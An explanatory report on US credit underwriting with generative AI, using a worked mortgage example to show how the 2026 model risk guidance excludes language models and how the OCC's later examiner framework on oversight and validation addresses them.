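# Generative AI in Credit Underwriting and the Rules for Managing Model Risk

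## How a loan is underwritten and where generative models come in

In credit underwriting, a lender collects evidence about an applicant's income, debts and past borrowing, judges how likely the applicant is to repay, and then sets terms or refuses the loan. US banks have long used statistical models for part of this work, and they have a set of practices, called model risk management, for catching models that are wrong or that staff misuse. Lenders now also use generative models, AI models that produce new text or other content. In lending these are nearly always large language models, which are neural networks trained on text that answer a written instruction (a prompt) with more text. How well the older practices suit language models depends on what the models do with a loan file. A mortgage application is a good example because it involves so much paperwork.

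### One application, from pay stub to notice

Consider a fictional applicant who earns $30 an hour for a guaranteed 40-hour week, picks up some overtime, and wants to buy a house.

The lender starts with documents because it cannot rely on the applicant's word. The U.S. Code's *Minimum standards for residential mortgage loans* requires it to verify income from W-2 forms (yearly wage statements from employers), tax returns, payroll receipts, bank records or other third-party papers. The ability-to-repay rule from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB, 2013), a federal regulator, also requires the lender to consider eight factors, including income, employment, existing debts, the new monthly payment and credit history, but lets the lender choose its underwriting model.

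Much of the detail in underwriting rules comes from the companies that later buy the loans. The largest of these rulebooks is the Selling Guide of Fannie Mae, a government-sponsored company that buys mortgages from lenders and turns them into securities. Its rules change often. For example, the March revisions described in Fannie Mae's *income assessment simplified* took effect on 1 June 2026. Lenders now need only the latest W-2 and a pay stub to document base pay, where they used to need W-2s for two years.

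The lender uses the documents to calculate qualifying income, the monthly income it will accept for the decision. Base pay is the easiest part to calculate. Fannie Mae's *B3-3.3-01, Base Income* (2026) treats an hourly rate with guaranteed hours as fixed income and requires the lender to check the monthly figure against the applicant's year-to-date earnings. Here, $30 an hour comes to $62,400 a year, or $5,200 a month.

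Overtime is harder to assess because it isn't guaranteed to continue. Under a former federal standard, as published in CFPB (2020), lenders had to average overtime over the past two years and document its trend. The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD), which runs the government's mortgage insurance programme, has a stricter formula. For an applicant with a two-year history, it caps the overtime that lenders can count at the two-year average (HUD, 2022). Fannie Mae's current rule depends on how often the employer pays the overtime and whether the trend is stable, rising or falling, according to Pennymac's *Fannie Mae Income Assessment Policy Updates*, a summary for lenders that sell loans to Pennymac.

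This applicant earned $4,500 in overtime in each of the last two years. That averages $375 a month over 24 months and brings monthly qualifying income to $5,575. Overtime was steady, so the average is a fair forecast. Had the applicant earned $6,000 in the first year and $3,000 in the second, the average would still be $375, but current overtime would be $250 a month, and an underwriter would have to decide which figure to use.

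The next figure is the debt-to-income ratio, which is monthly debt payments divided by qualifying monthly income. The debts here total $2,500 a month: $1,900 for the new mortgage with its taxes and insurance, $400 for a car loan and $200 in minimum card payments. Fannie Mae's *B3-6-02, Debt-to-Income Ratios* (2025) excludes an installment loan with ten months or less to run, unless its payments significantly affect the borrower's ability to meet other obligations. So if the car loan had nine payments left, it might be excluded, which would lower the ratio to 37.7%. Lease payments count however soon the lease ends.

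With all debts counted, the ratio is $2,500 divided by $5,575, or 44.8%. Suppose the lender's software makes one mistake and divides 24 months of overtime by 12.

| | Overtime divided by 24 (right) | Overtime divided by 12 (wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| Base pay per month | $5,200 | $5,200 |
| Overtime per month | $375 | $750 |
| Qualifying income | $5,575 | $5,950 |
| Monthly debts | $2,500 | $2,500 |
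| Debt-to-income ratio | 44.8% | 42.0% |
| Against a 43% limit | Fails | Passes |

The mistake is easy to make because the employer enters overtime on the standard employment verification form separately for the year to date and for each of two past years. Software that adds two of those yearly figures and divides by 12 gets $750. Fannie Mae's guide used to include a warning about a similar error. Under the 2018 text, which survives in ACES's *B3-3.1-01* (2018), the lender must divide an annual bonus paid in March by 12, because dividing it by the three months elapsed gives a much higher and inaccurate monthly figure.

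The mistake is also easy to catch if someone checks. An income of $5,950 a month comes to $71,400 a year, but the applicant's gross pay was $66,900 in each of the last two years.

Using the wrong divisor changes the outcome only when the lender's limit lies between the two ratios, 42.0% and 44.8%. The 43% limit in the table does, but it is illustrative. It was the ceiling for the main category of "qualified mortgage", a loan that gives the lender some protection from liability, until the rule in Federal Register (2020) changed the test. Fannie Mae's present limits fall outside that range. They are 36% for loans that a person underwrites by hand, rising to 45% for borrowers with good enough scores and reserves, and 50% for loans that go through its automated system. Across thousands of applications, though, some will always be close enough to a limit for the error to change the outcome.

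Lenders can also discover a wrong figure late. If a lender learns before closing that the borrower's income is lower, and the debt-to-income ratio rises by more than a set tolerance, Fannie Mae requires the lender to underwrite the loan again. In practice, according to *Mortgage Underwriters Get an AI Agent Assist*, from the trade publication PYMNTS, an income error goes unnoticed until the loan falls through.

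The lender also obtains a credit score, which a scoring company computes from the applicant's borrowing record. In September 2026 the Federal Housing Finance Agency, which oversees Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, let every lender that sells them mortgages use a newer score, VantageScore 4.0, as Liezel Once (2026) reports in *FHFA opens VantageScore 4.0 to all GSE lenders immediately*. By late November VantageScore had more than 20% of the mortgage securitization market, according to Mav Rodriguez (2026) in *VantageScore captures over 20% of mortgage securitization market*.

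The lender then decides whether to approve the loan. Many lenders submit the file to Desktop Underwriter, Fannie Mae's automated system, whose recommendation reflects both the loan's risk and whether Fannie Mae could buy it. An approval usually comes with conditions, such as providing a missing pay stub or explaining a large deposit, that the lender has to clear before closing.

If the lender refuses the loan or offers worse terms, it must send an adverse action notice that gives the specific principal reasons or tells the applicant how to get them. For the applicant with a 44.8% ratio against a 43% limit, the reason would be that debts were too high for income. A second applicant with the same pay but debts of $2,300 would have a correct ratio of 41.3%. If the software treated a month as exactly four weeks, it would calculate base pay as $4,800 and the ratio as 44.4%. The lender would then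 turn down someone who qualified, and the reason in the notice would match the file but be false.

### A scorecard and a language model side by side

A scorecard is a statistical credit model, usually a logistic regression, that turns borrower data into a score or a probability of default. Desktop Underwriter began as a system of this general type. Fannie Mae's 2017 notice *Desktop Underwriter Version 10.1* describes a statistical evaluation that assigns points to risk factors from the loan application and credit report.

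A toy version with two inputs and made-up weights shows the mechanics. Let

z = −4.0 + 0.05 × (debt-to-income ratio − 36) + 0.8 × (late payments in the past two years)

probability of default = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The first applicant, with a debt ratio of 44.8 and one late payment, gets z = −4.0 + 0.44 + 0.8 = −2.76, which is a default probability of 6.0%. The same inputs always give the same result, and an analyst can see that the late payment added more to z (0.8) than the debt ratio did (0.44). Real scorecards have more inputs, but developers still choose and name a limited set, and the weights stay fixed until someone re-estimates them. Fannie Mae added machine learning models to Desktop Underwriter in January 2026, as WTOP's *No Broker, No Bank, No Problem* (2026) notes. These models have more complicated weights, but they still estimate risk from loan data and don't generate text.

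A language model accepts whatever text the user supplies instead of a set list of inputs. Many current models also accept images, so a lender can supply a photograph of a pay stub and ask the model to find the overtime. The software breaks this material into small pieces called tokens and passes them through a network with billions of weights, which produces a probability for every token that might come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats until the answer is complete. No single weight stands for income or late payments, so nobody can read off the contribution of each as an analyst can with the toy scorecard.

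Answers vary because of how the software picks each token. Suppose, to simplify a little, that the network gives "375" a probability of 0.9 and "750" a probability of 0.1 when it reaches the monthly overtime figure. If the software picks at random using those probabilities, about one run in ten gives the wrong income for the same applicant with the same documents. A lender can set the software to always take the most likely token, which removes most of the variation, although small differences in how the computers process requests can still change an answer. This setting doesn't ensure that the answer is correct, because if the probabilities were reversed, the system would return $750 almost every time.

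A bank that builds a scorecard has the data, the code and the weights. A language model usually belongs to another company, which runs it on its own computers and may update or retire it on its own schedule. A lender that tested one version in March could therefore be using a different one by September without having changed anything itself. The prompt also affects the model's output, and the lender's staff can change its wording in an afternoon.

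The two kinds of model are also used on the same loan file. If a language model supplies the wrong income, the toy scorecard receives a ratio of 42.0 instead of 44.8 and returns a default probability of 5.2%. A bank that checked only the scorecard would miss the error, because the scorecard's weights are still correct.

### What a language model can do in a loan file

Lenders can give a language model five kinds of work, which run from the least direct influence on the decision to the most.

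1. Extracting figures. The model finds the numbers and names in pay stubs, tax forms and bank statements and puts them into fields. This is more than copying. Toles, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *MortarBench*, a set of test tasks for mortgage software, include matching payroll deposits to the right employer, spotting large deposits that need scrutiny and identifying joint account holders.

2. Calculating income. Here the model, or ordinary code working from its output, chooses a rule and applies it. The arithmetic is trivial and the choice of rule is not. If the applicant's employer confirms a raise to $32 an hour, the lender may count it before it starts, provided that the pay is fixed, the loan is for a purchase or a limited cash-out refinance, the raise takes effect within 60 days of the date on the loan note, and the employer is not a relative or an interested party, as Fannie Mae's *Top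 Trending Selling FAQs* (2026) explain. That raise would bring the ratio to 42.2%, legitimately this time. Other rules call for plain judgement. Under Fannie Mae's *B3-3.2-02, Standards for Employment-Related Income* (2026), a lender may accept a work history shorter than two years if "positive factors" reasonably offset it. Responsibility does not move to the tool. Even for Fannie Mae's own Income Calculator, Fannie Mae (2026) leaves the lender to investigate and resolve any conflicting information that could affect the result.

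3. Drafting a credit memo. A credit memo is the written case for or against a loan, which the person or committee with authority to approve it reads before signing. It is most common in lending to businesses. The model influences the decision through emphasis, by what goes in the first paragraph and what drops out. A memo that gives the ratio as 42.0% and within policy also offers its reader little reason to open the pay stubs.

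4. Clearing conditions as an agent. Agentic AI is a generative model that someone has set up to take a series of actions with tools. In a mortgage it might notice that a bank statement is missing, write to the applicant, examine the reply and mark the condition as met. It therefore changes the state of the loan file, and its mistakes are actions that someone may have to undo. Lenders in this business expect to account for those actions. Sundeep Mathur, an executive at the technology company Tavant, predicts in PYMNTS's *The Housing Market Hands More Decisions to AI* that the auditor will come along and say, "Show me that this is sound."

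5. Recommending a decision. The model takes in the file and proposes approval, refusal or particular terms. Even if a person makes the final choice, the recommendation comes first and may settle it.

Influence in this sense is a poor guide to how much harm a mistake can do. The overtime error occurs in the second job, and it can turn a refusal into an approval. It also spreads, because the memo repeats the figure, the agent finds no income condition left to clear, and the recommendation relies on a ratio that nobody has recalculated. One language model may do all five jobs, whereas a scorecard does only the job it was built for. *The do-it-all machine* (Xiao, 2026) describes banks racing to understand the risks of such multi-purpose systems.

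Model risk management is meant to limit the harm from acting on wrong model output or using sound output for the wrong purpose. Reviewers check whether a model works and where it fails, ideally before the bank relies on it and then for as long as it is in use. They need enough expertise and independence to be objective, and enough influence to get the model changed. The regulators' current guidance, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), covers the scorecard in this example but not the language model.

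## What the 2011 and 2026 model risk guidance asks for and leaves out

Three federal agencies supervise US banks. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) oversees national banks, and the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) share most of the others. Besides binding rules, the agencies issue supervisory guidance, which describes what they regard as sound practice. Guidance isn't binding, but examiners use it when they inspect banks, so its wording matters.

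The OCC's Bulletin 1997-24, *Credit Scoring Models: Examination Guidance*, included an appendix on safety, soundness and compliance. In 2000, the OCC issued a bulletin on validating models of every kind. The OCC and the Federal Reserve then issued the much broader *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), which the Federal Reserve sent to banks as letter SR 11-7 and the OCC as Bulletin 2011-12. The FDIC adopted it in June 2017. The three agencies replaced it on 17 April 2026. The OCC withdrew the 1997 credit scoring bulletin the same day, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin announcing the change.

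### What counted as a model in 2011

The 2011 guidance defines a model as a quantitative method, system or approach that uses statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theory to turn input data into "quantitative estimates". A model has three components. In the toy scorecard, the input component supplies the debt-to-income ratio and the number of late payments, the processing component is the formula, and the reporting component shows the default probability to an underwriter.

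The definition of a model allows inputs that are qualitative or based on expert judgement, provided that the output is quantitative. A language model that reads an employment form and returns $375 of monthly overtime arguably counts as a model, because it uses a statistical method to produce a number, though one could object that a figure copied from a page isn't an estimate. When the same language model drafts a credit memo, it doesn't fit the definition, because the output is prose.

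The Federal Reserve and OCC added a footnote about methods that were too qualitative to fit the definition of a model. They wrote that banks should still put these methods through "a rigorous control process", but didn't describe the process.

### What the 2011 guidance asked of banks

Validation had three parts, and each is easiest to see on a scorecard.

- **Conceptual soundness.** A reviewer examines how the developers built the model: which variables they chose and why, what they assumed, what they tested, and whether the data resemble the bank's own customers. The reviewer may also change an input slightly to see whether the output moves by a sensible amount. If a default probability doubled when the debt ratio rose from 44.8 to 44.9, something would be wrong.
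- **Ongoing monitoring.** Once the model is in use, staff check that the input data are still accurate and that only approved people can change the code. They also track overrides, the cases in which someone sets the model's answer aside. A high override rate often means that the model needs revising. Another check, called benchmarking, compares the model with a second model or data source.
- **Outcomes analysis.** The bank compares predictions with results. If the scorecard gave a group of borrowers a 6% chance of default, about 6% of them should have defaulted. Since defaults take years to accumulate, the agencies also wanted early-warning measures that start soon after launch.

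Banks had to review every model at least once a year, but the review could simply confirm that earlier validation work was still good enough. Full validation at some fixed interval was "generally good practice". This distinction was evidently unclear, since the OCC issued Bulletin 2025-26 to tell community banks (small, mostly local ones) that its guidance did not require annual validation.

If validation found significant deficiencies, the bank was to stop using the model or use it only under very tight constraints until the deficiencies were fixed. It was to reject a model with flaws too severe to fix.

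The documentation had to let a person unfamiliar with the model understand how it operates, its limits and its assumptions. Each bank also needed a firm-wide inventory of models in use, in development or recently retired. Useful entries would list a model's purpose, inputs, outputs and restrictions, the people responsible for it, and the dates of past and planned validation.

The agencies based all of this on a principle they called "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by informed, objective people who can get a model changed. It depends on incentives, competence and influence. A validator whose bonus rises with loan volume has the wrong incentives. One who can't follow the mathematics isn't competent to object, and one whose findings the head of lending can ignore has no influence. Separate reporting lines help, but the Federal Reserve and OCC wanted independence judged by actions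 and outcomes, such as whether models had changed after validation.

They were also sceptical of relying on a model's users to find its faults, because users are less likely to question a result that works in their favour. In the mortgage example with the overtime error, a loan officer who wants the loan to close has no reason to question a ratio of 42.0%. Someone at the bank would be more likely to object to an error that turned away a good applicant.

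### How far it reached machine learning and generative tools

A machine learning model that estimates the probability of default clearly met the 2011 definition, because it uses statistics and returns a number. The agencies were concerned about whether the practices suited such models. ABA Banking Journal's *Agencies Seek Information on Banks’ Use of AI, Machine Learning* (2021) reports that in March 2021 they asked financial institutions how they used AI and machine learning, how they governed it and what they found difficult.

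The limits of the definition were less clear. Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the two texts, notes that the 2011 wording could cover a wide range of quantitative tools. In April 2021, the agencies addressed this for systems that detect money laundering, deciding that whether such a system was a model depended on the bank, and that a simple tool flagging transactions on a single factor was not one.

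For generative tools, the best evidence comes from a critic, Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, who spoke on AI at a regulators' roundtable ten days after the replacement. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Financial System*, Bowman (2026) said supervisors had over time expanded the old guidance "beyond its original purpose to apply it in unintended ways". She was explaining why the new text leaves out generative AI, which suggests that at least some examiners had been applying the old text to it. But the speech gives no examples, and it doesn't show how many banks put a language model through the validation they would give a scorecard, or what happened when they tried.

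### The 2026 rewrite

The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, has the same title as the old one and is much shorter. It adds the word "complex" to the definition of a model, which is now a "complex quantitative method, system, or approach". The agencies don't define "complex", but their definition no longer covers simple arithmetic, such as the calculations in a spreadsheet, or software that follows fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. The new text also drops the sentences about a model's three components and about qualitative inputs.

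The agencies also narrowed the definition of model risk. The 2011 guidance defined it as the potential for adverse consequences, including financial loss, poor decisions and damage to a bank's reputation, while the 2026 guidance limits it to adverse *financial* consequences. The Federal Reserve had already dropped reputational risk from its examinations in June 2025, according to a notice on *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), its cover letter to the old guidance. When a lender refused the second mortgage applicant because its software treated a month as four weeks, the applicant lost a house, but the bank lost only the profit on one loan, which hardly counts as model risk under the new definition.

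| | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Size of bank | No threshold at the OCC or Federal Reserve; $1 billion in assets at the FDIC, with exceptions | Mostly banks with over $30 billion in assets |
| Routine review | Every model, at least once a year | No set interval |
| Use before validation | If validation isn't feasible, with other controls | Also for an urgent business need, with other controls |
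| Board of directors | Approves policies and reviews them yearly, itself or through delegates | Clear roles and accountability |
| Vendor models | Evidence from the vendor, the bank's own validation, a contingency plan | Understanding, validation and monitoring; no mention of a contingency plan |
| Generative AI | Not mentioned | Excluded |

The 2011 guidance called for more rigour where models mattered more, but it left banks to work out what that meant. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies now base a model's materiality on its exposure and purpose. Exposure is how much the model's output weighs in business decisions, which a bank can measure by, for example, the size of the loan portfolio. On purpose, a model that helps to meet a regulatory requirement or manage financial risk generally counts as riskier. A bank might deem a scorecard for a $10 million trial product immaterial, and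 would then only need to list the model, monitor its performance and check whether the product had grown. A scorecard behind $8 billion of mortgages would need thorough validation. Materiality is separate from inherent risk, which comes from the model itself and rises with its complexity and number of assumptions.

Banks below the $30 billion threshold can rely on their own internal practices unless they have many complex models or do business outside traditional community banking. Sullivan & Cromwell connect the figure to the OCC's dividing line for community banks. The threshold takes many lenders out of the guidance because of their size, before the type of model they use is considered. Mortgage companies that aren't banks or part of a banking group were never covered by either the 2011 or the 2026 guidance.

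Banks generally validate a model before they use it. The 2011 guidance made an exception when validation wasn't yet possible, for instance because data were scarce. The 2026 text gives a different example, "an urgent business need". A bank that uses a model before validating it should pay more attention to the model's limitations, tell the people affected about them, and consider limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely. Time pressure is much more common than missing data, so the 2026 text is looser, although its safeguards are similar.

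**Vendor models.** In 2011 the agencies expected a vendor to supply test results, a statement of limitations and evidence of how it developed the product, and expected the bank to rely on sensitivity analysis and benchmarking where it couldn't inspect the code. The bank also needed as much in-house knowledge as possible and a plan in case the vendor withdrew the product. In the 2026 version, the agencies accept that a bank may not receive the code, data or methodology, but say the principles still apply. The bank should validate the product, understand its design and development data, monitor it and document any customization. Sullivan & Cromwell point out that the 2026 version omits the contingency plan, and advise banks that depend heavily on outside models to consider that omission carefully.

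The most striking change is in what happens to a bank that ignores the guidance. The 2011 text was also formally nonbinding, but it was full of references to "supervisory expectations". The 2026 text states that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". In the FDIC's letter announcing the change to its banks, *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026), non-compliance "alone" will not bring criticism, which leaves more room for an examiner to mention it alongside another failing.

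A footnote limits the promise. Supervisors may still act on violations of law, or on "unsafe or unsound practices", that stem from insufficient management of model risk. In federal banking law, unsafe or unsound practices are those that put a bank at abnormal risk of loss. Suppose a large bank never validated its mortgage scorecard. An examiner can't criticize the bank for departing from the guidance, but can act if years of scorecard errors have left it holding billions in badly underpriced loans. The guidance therefore no longer gives examiners a reason to object early, when validation does the most good.

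### Footnote 3

A footnote to the definition of a model excludes generative and agentic AI models from the guidance because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The principles apply to traditional statistical models and to AI that is neither generative nor agentic. For anything the guidance doesn't cover, the agencies want a bank to choose suitable controls based on its general risk management practices.

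The third footnote of the 2011 guidance also dealt with tools that weren't models. There the agencies set a standard, though a vague one, by asking for a rigorous process. In 2026 they instead ask the bank to work out what is appropriate. A bank that looked carefully at its document reader and concluded that it needed only an occasional spot check would be doing what the 2026 footnote describes.

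The guidance excludes generative AI regardless of the task it performs. Before language models, a bank might have used a neural network, trained on thousands of labelled forms, to find the overtime box and read the amount. The principles apply to that network because it is non-generative AI, at least if its reading counts as a quantitative estimate. If the bank replaces it with a language model, the same task falls outside the guidance, even though an error would do the same damage.

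The income reader would have ranked near the top on the materiality test and called for more oversight than many of the scorecards that remain in scope. Its exposure is large because it handles every mortgage application, and its purpose is to help the bank verify income, which federal law requires.

### The income pipeline, part by part

In the mortgage example, a lender's software turns the applicant's documents into a decision in four steps. The 2026 definition sorts them as follows.

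| Part | What it does | Guidance applies? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | Reads the pay stub and employment form and returns the overtime for each year | No | Generative AI |
| Averaging code | Adds the two years and divides by 24 | No | Simple arithmetic |
| Ratio limit | Refuses any ratio above 43% | No | Fixed rule |
| Scorecard | Turns the ratio and late payments into a default probability | Yes | Statistical method that produces a numerical estimate |

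Two of these answers could change with the details. If the language model does the averaging itself, the guidance excludes the arithmetic because it is generative, which makes no practical difference. The ratio limit is less clear, because the exclusion covers only rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory underpinning "their design or use". If a bank picked 43% because its own data showed defaults climbing beyond that point, it has a statistical reason for the rule, and someone could argue that the guidance covers the limit. That argument would not apply if the bank had copied the number from an old regulation.

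The error that caused the trouble, dividing 24 months of overtime by 12, is in the averaging code. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and OCC singled out spreadsheets and other home-made tools that generate quantitative estimates as "particularly prone to model risk". In 2026 the agencies named spreadsheet arithmetic as an example of what isn't a model. They had a reason, since validating every spreadsheet in a large bank would waste a huge amount of effort, but as a result the 2026 guidance covers neither the part that read the overtime nor the part that averaged it.

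If the lender has no scorecard and decides on the ratio limit alone, nothing in the pipeline is covered.

### Does the language model come back in through the scorecard?

The 2026 guidance arguably applies to a language model that supplies the income figure for a scorecard. It lists the quality of inputs among the things that determine a model's inherent risk, and says model testing may include a "critical assessment of data quality, relevance, and inputs". The agencies also want banks to consider risk in aggregate, including dependencies among models, and they count data bought from outside companies among the vendor products that a bank should validate. So a bank that validates its scorecard properly has to trace the income figure back to the language model.

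This argument would have been much stronger under the 2011 guidance, which described an "information input component" as part of the model and required validation of every component, including inputs. A language model that supplies the scorecard's income figure fits that description well. The 2011 guidance also told banks to verify, as a regular part of monitoring, that their data inputs "continue to be accurate". The 2026 guidance mentions inputs mostly as a factor to weigh or a test a bank may run.

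An input check could catch an error that outcomes analysis on the scorecard would almost certainly miss, even years later with a full set of results. Suppose the software gets the overtime wrong for one in ten of 10,000 borrowers identical to the first applicant. The toy scorecard should give all of them a default probability of 5.95%, but it gives the affected thousand 5.22%, so it predicts 588 defaults in total. If the scorecard is otherwise right, the expected number is 595. Chance alone typically moves the total by about 24 in either direction, which is much more than this difference of seven.

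Suppose the validator pulls 50 loan files at random and compares the recorded income with the documents. If one file in ten is wrong, the chance of finding no errors is 0.9 to the power of 50, or about half a percent. This check takes an afternoon and is more likely to reveal the errors than several years of default data.

For a bank that takes the guidance's language on inputs seriously, the guidance therefore does cover the income figure, but it covers the language model only in part. A validator who finds five bad files has grounds to question the data feeding the scorecard, and would naturally ask what produced the errors. The guidance doesn't explain, however, how to examine a prompt or what to do when the vendor switches to a new version. The check also covers only the figures a scorecard uses, so someone validating the scorecard has no reason to look at a credit memo or at the conditions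 an agent marked as met.

An examiner could also push the argument too far by demanding full validation of a language model because it feeds a scorecard. The agencies explicitly excluded generative models, and such a demand looks very much like the stretching that Bowman complained about. Under the narrower reading that fits both parts of the text, a bank should test whether the scorecard's inputs are right and use its own risk management to decide what else the language model needs.

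### Gap, restraint or no relief

Commentators disagree about what the exclusion amounts to.

American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* argues that the 2026 guidance leaves bankers to resolve many of their concerns about AI, especially agentic AI, themselves. It cites a report by Gallagher Re and MIT in which US lawsuits related to generative AI grew 978% between 2021 and 2025. That figure is weak support because hardly anyone used generative AI in 2021, so almost any later count would be a large increase, and it isn't specific to lending. Better evidence is that the OCC itself expects banks may expand their use of generative and agentic AI "for material financial decisions", according to Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026). State attorneys general have raised the concern with Congress and want it to move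 in the opposite direction from the banking agencies, Pape (2026) reports in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*.

Bowman defends the exclusion as sensible restraint, arguing that new technology may need a different approach and that stretching a text written for other purposes could keep banks, especially small ones, from using helpful tools. The argument has some merit. The same OCC report lists "validation challenges where industry approaches are evolving" among the problems with advanced AI, and regulators who prescribed a method now might lock in a poor one.

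The 2026 guidance is so light that it weakens the restraint argument. It sets no required interval for validation and promises that banks won't be criticised for non-compliance, so covering generative AI would have added little formal burden. Much of what it recommends, such as stating a purpose, testing before use and monitoring performance afterwards, would make sense for any software that influences a loan. Defenders can reply that the 2011 guidance was also formally nonbinding, yet supervisors still relied on it. Whether excluding generative AI was necessary depends on whether examiners honour the new promise, and it is too early to know.

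Others hold that the exclusion does not relieve banks of the duty to manage risk. Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, thinks the agencies are signalling that the technology moves too fast for definitive guidance, but argues that banks must address its risks regardless. Sullivan & Cromwell reach the same conclusion from the text, which they read as leaving the excluded tools subject to the risk management expectations that apply to banks in general. Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, adds that examiners already have tools to make sure AI systems operate safely.

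This last group is right about the duty. Footnote 3 tells banks to decide on controls for whatever the guidance leaves out, and the power to act against unsafe or unsound practices doesn't depend on how anyone defines a model. But there is a gap in that a duty to have appropriate controls is hard to apply if nobody has described them. One large bank might have independent staff test its income reader on 2,000 files before launch, while another relies on the vendor's brochure. The footnote gives an examiner little basis for telling the second bank that it fell short, at least until the loans go wrong.

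### The request for information

In the April bulletin, the OCC announced that the three agencies planned to issue a request for information "in the near future" on model risk management generally and banks' use of AI in particular, including generative and agentic AI. A request for information is a published list of questions that anyone may answer. *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* (The Financial Express, 2026) explained in June that such requests impose no rules but help agencies gather views before they decide whether to act. Goodwin took the plan as a sign that formal guidance was coming.

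The agencies' joint request was still only planned in July, according to *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), by the consulting firm CRA. As far as public announcements show, the agencies had not issued it by early December 2026, nearly eight months after promising it. In November the OCC published a framework for examiners who review banks' generative and agentic systems (OCC, 2026), but it is a resource for the agency's own staff and doesn't replace the joint request.

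A prompt request to the industry would not guarantee guidance. The agencies asked the industry similar questions in March 2021, and the text they issued five years later leaves out the newest kind of AI. In her speech, Bowman again raised the central question: "What aspects of model risk management should apply to AI?"

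## What bank examiners ask about models outside the guidance

The 2026 guidance lets each bank choose its own controls for generative AI, but examiners still inspect the bank. An opinion writer in American Banker argued that the OCC was right to remove a framework that didn't fit language models, but that removing it without a replacement was risky because examiners would keep asking questions.

Some of those questions are now public. State regulators published an examination guide in September 2026, and the OCC published a framework for its own examiners in November. Reuters has also reported what federal regulators were asking banks, citing people familiar with the matter.

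### What the OCC means by "super intelligence"

The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), issued on 4 November as Bulletin 2026-54, introduces a framework for examiners who review how banks use AI in ordinary business. Its list of examples begins with credit decisions.

The term "super intelligence", or SI, comes from Executive Order 14434, which the Federal Register published on 2 October. Following the order, the OCC uses it for everything that federal law had called artificial intelligence, along with the technology's "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities". AI researchers usually reserve the term for a machine that far outperforms people at almost everything, but the OCC doesn't mean that. The underlying legal definition covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions, so even the toy scorecard with two inputs would probably count.

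The OCC therefore needed another way to separate scorecards from language models, and it gave one in a footnote. The 2026 guidance covers models that are neither generative nor agentic, and the framework is "more applicable" to generative or agentic models. This wording is loose enough that an examiner could still apply an idea from the framework to a scorecard.

Another footnote discloses that the OCC prepared the framework with the help of SI, and that a human reviewed, edited and approved the text.

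### Six pillars and sixteen components

The OCC divides the subject into sixteen components, each an area of control such as privacy or testing, and groups them under six pillars. Human oversight and cybersecurity each appear under two pillars. The last column of the table gives a question that an examiner might ask about the income reader in the mortgage example.

| Pillar | Components | Example for the income reader |
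|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Defined purpose and permitted use | May it calculate income, or only read it? |
| Risk | Risk classification and criticality assessment | What happens to an applicant if the figure is wrong? |
| Control | Human oversight; model risk management; data governance; privacy; compliance; cybersecurity | Who approves the figure before the lender uses it? |
| Oversight | Governance and accountability; human oversight; performance monitoring; reporting and transparency | Which executive answers for its errors? |
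| Resilience | Operational resilience; cybersecurity | How does the bank process loans if the vendor's service fails? |
| Assurance | Testing; documentation and auditability; third-party and vendor risk; internal audit and independent challenge | What shows that it still reads forms correctly after the last update? |

Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes what most of these headings cover. Under purpose, a bank may document what a system is and isn't for, who can start it, what data it can reach, what actions it can take and when a person must review or suspend it. The bank may do this before launch and again after a material change.

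A material change is harder to define for a language model than for a scorecard. Suppose a bank buys the income reader to copy two yearly overtime figures into a form. A year later, someone in the lending department adds a sentence to the prompt asking for the monthly average as well. The vendor, software and documents are the same, but the reader now does a calculation that nobody tested, and it could divide the two-year total by 12 instead of 24. A bank that watches only for new software would miss the change.

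The OCC distinguishes two forms of human oversight. A human *in* the loop approves each output before anyone uses it, while a human *on* the loop monitors the system and has the authority and practical ability to intervene. The right form for a given use may depend on its consequences, autonomy, reversibility and volume.

If a lender handles 200 applications a day and an underwriter needs five minutes to compare each income figure with the pay stub, a full review takes nearly 17 hours of work a day. A single underwriter would have to approve most of the figures unread. The same underwriter could check a random 20 files in 100 minutes and stop the reader if errors rose, but wrong figures in the other 180 files would go through. Law360's *OCC Says AI Presents A Double-Edged Sword To Banks* describes an earlier OCC report that found banks taking a "measured approach" to generative and agentic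 AI and generally keeping people involved in workflows, which is reassuring only if those people have enough time to check the output.

Monitoring may cover both average performance and rare events that could cause material harm. Suppose the income reader handles 10,000 files and gets 99% of them right. If all 100 errors fall among the 800 applicants with overtime, it is wrong for one in eight of them, and a bank that tracked only the average would miss the problem.

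### Model risk principles return as suggestions

The fifth component is titled "Model Risk Management Extensions". According to Morrison Foerster, certain model risk principles "may be instructive" for developing, using, validating, governing and monitoring these systems. The bank may adapt the scope, frequency and independence of that work to the potential consequences of the use, how fast the system changes, its non-determinism (the tendency to give different answers to the same input), and its reliance on outside or continuously updated models.

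The framework is compatible with footnote 3 of the 2026 guidance, which never forbade banks to use the principles, but it changes the starting point for a conversation with an examiner. In April, a bank could have told an examiner that validation was for other kinds of models. Since November, examiners have had an OCC document suggesting that validation is a reasonable place to begin.

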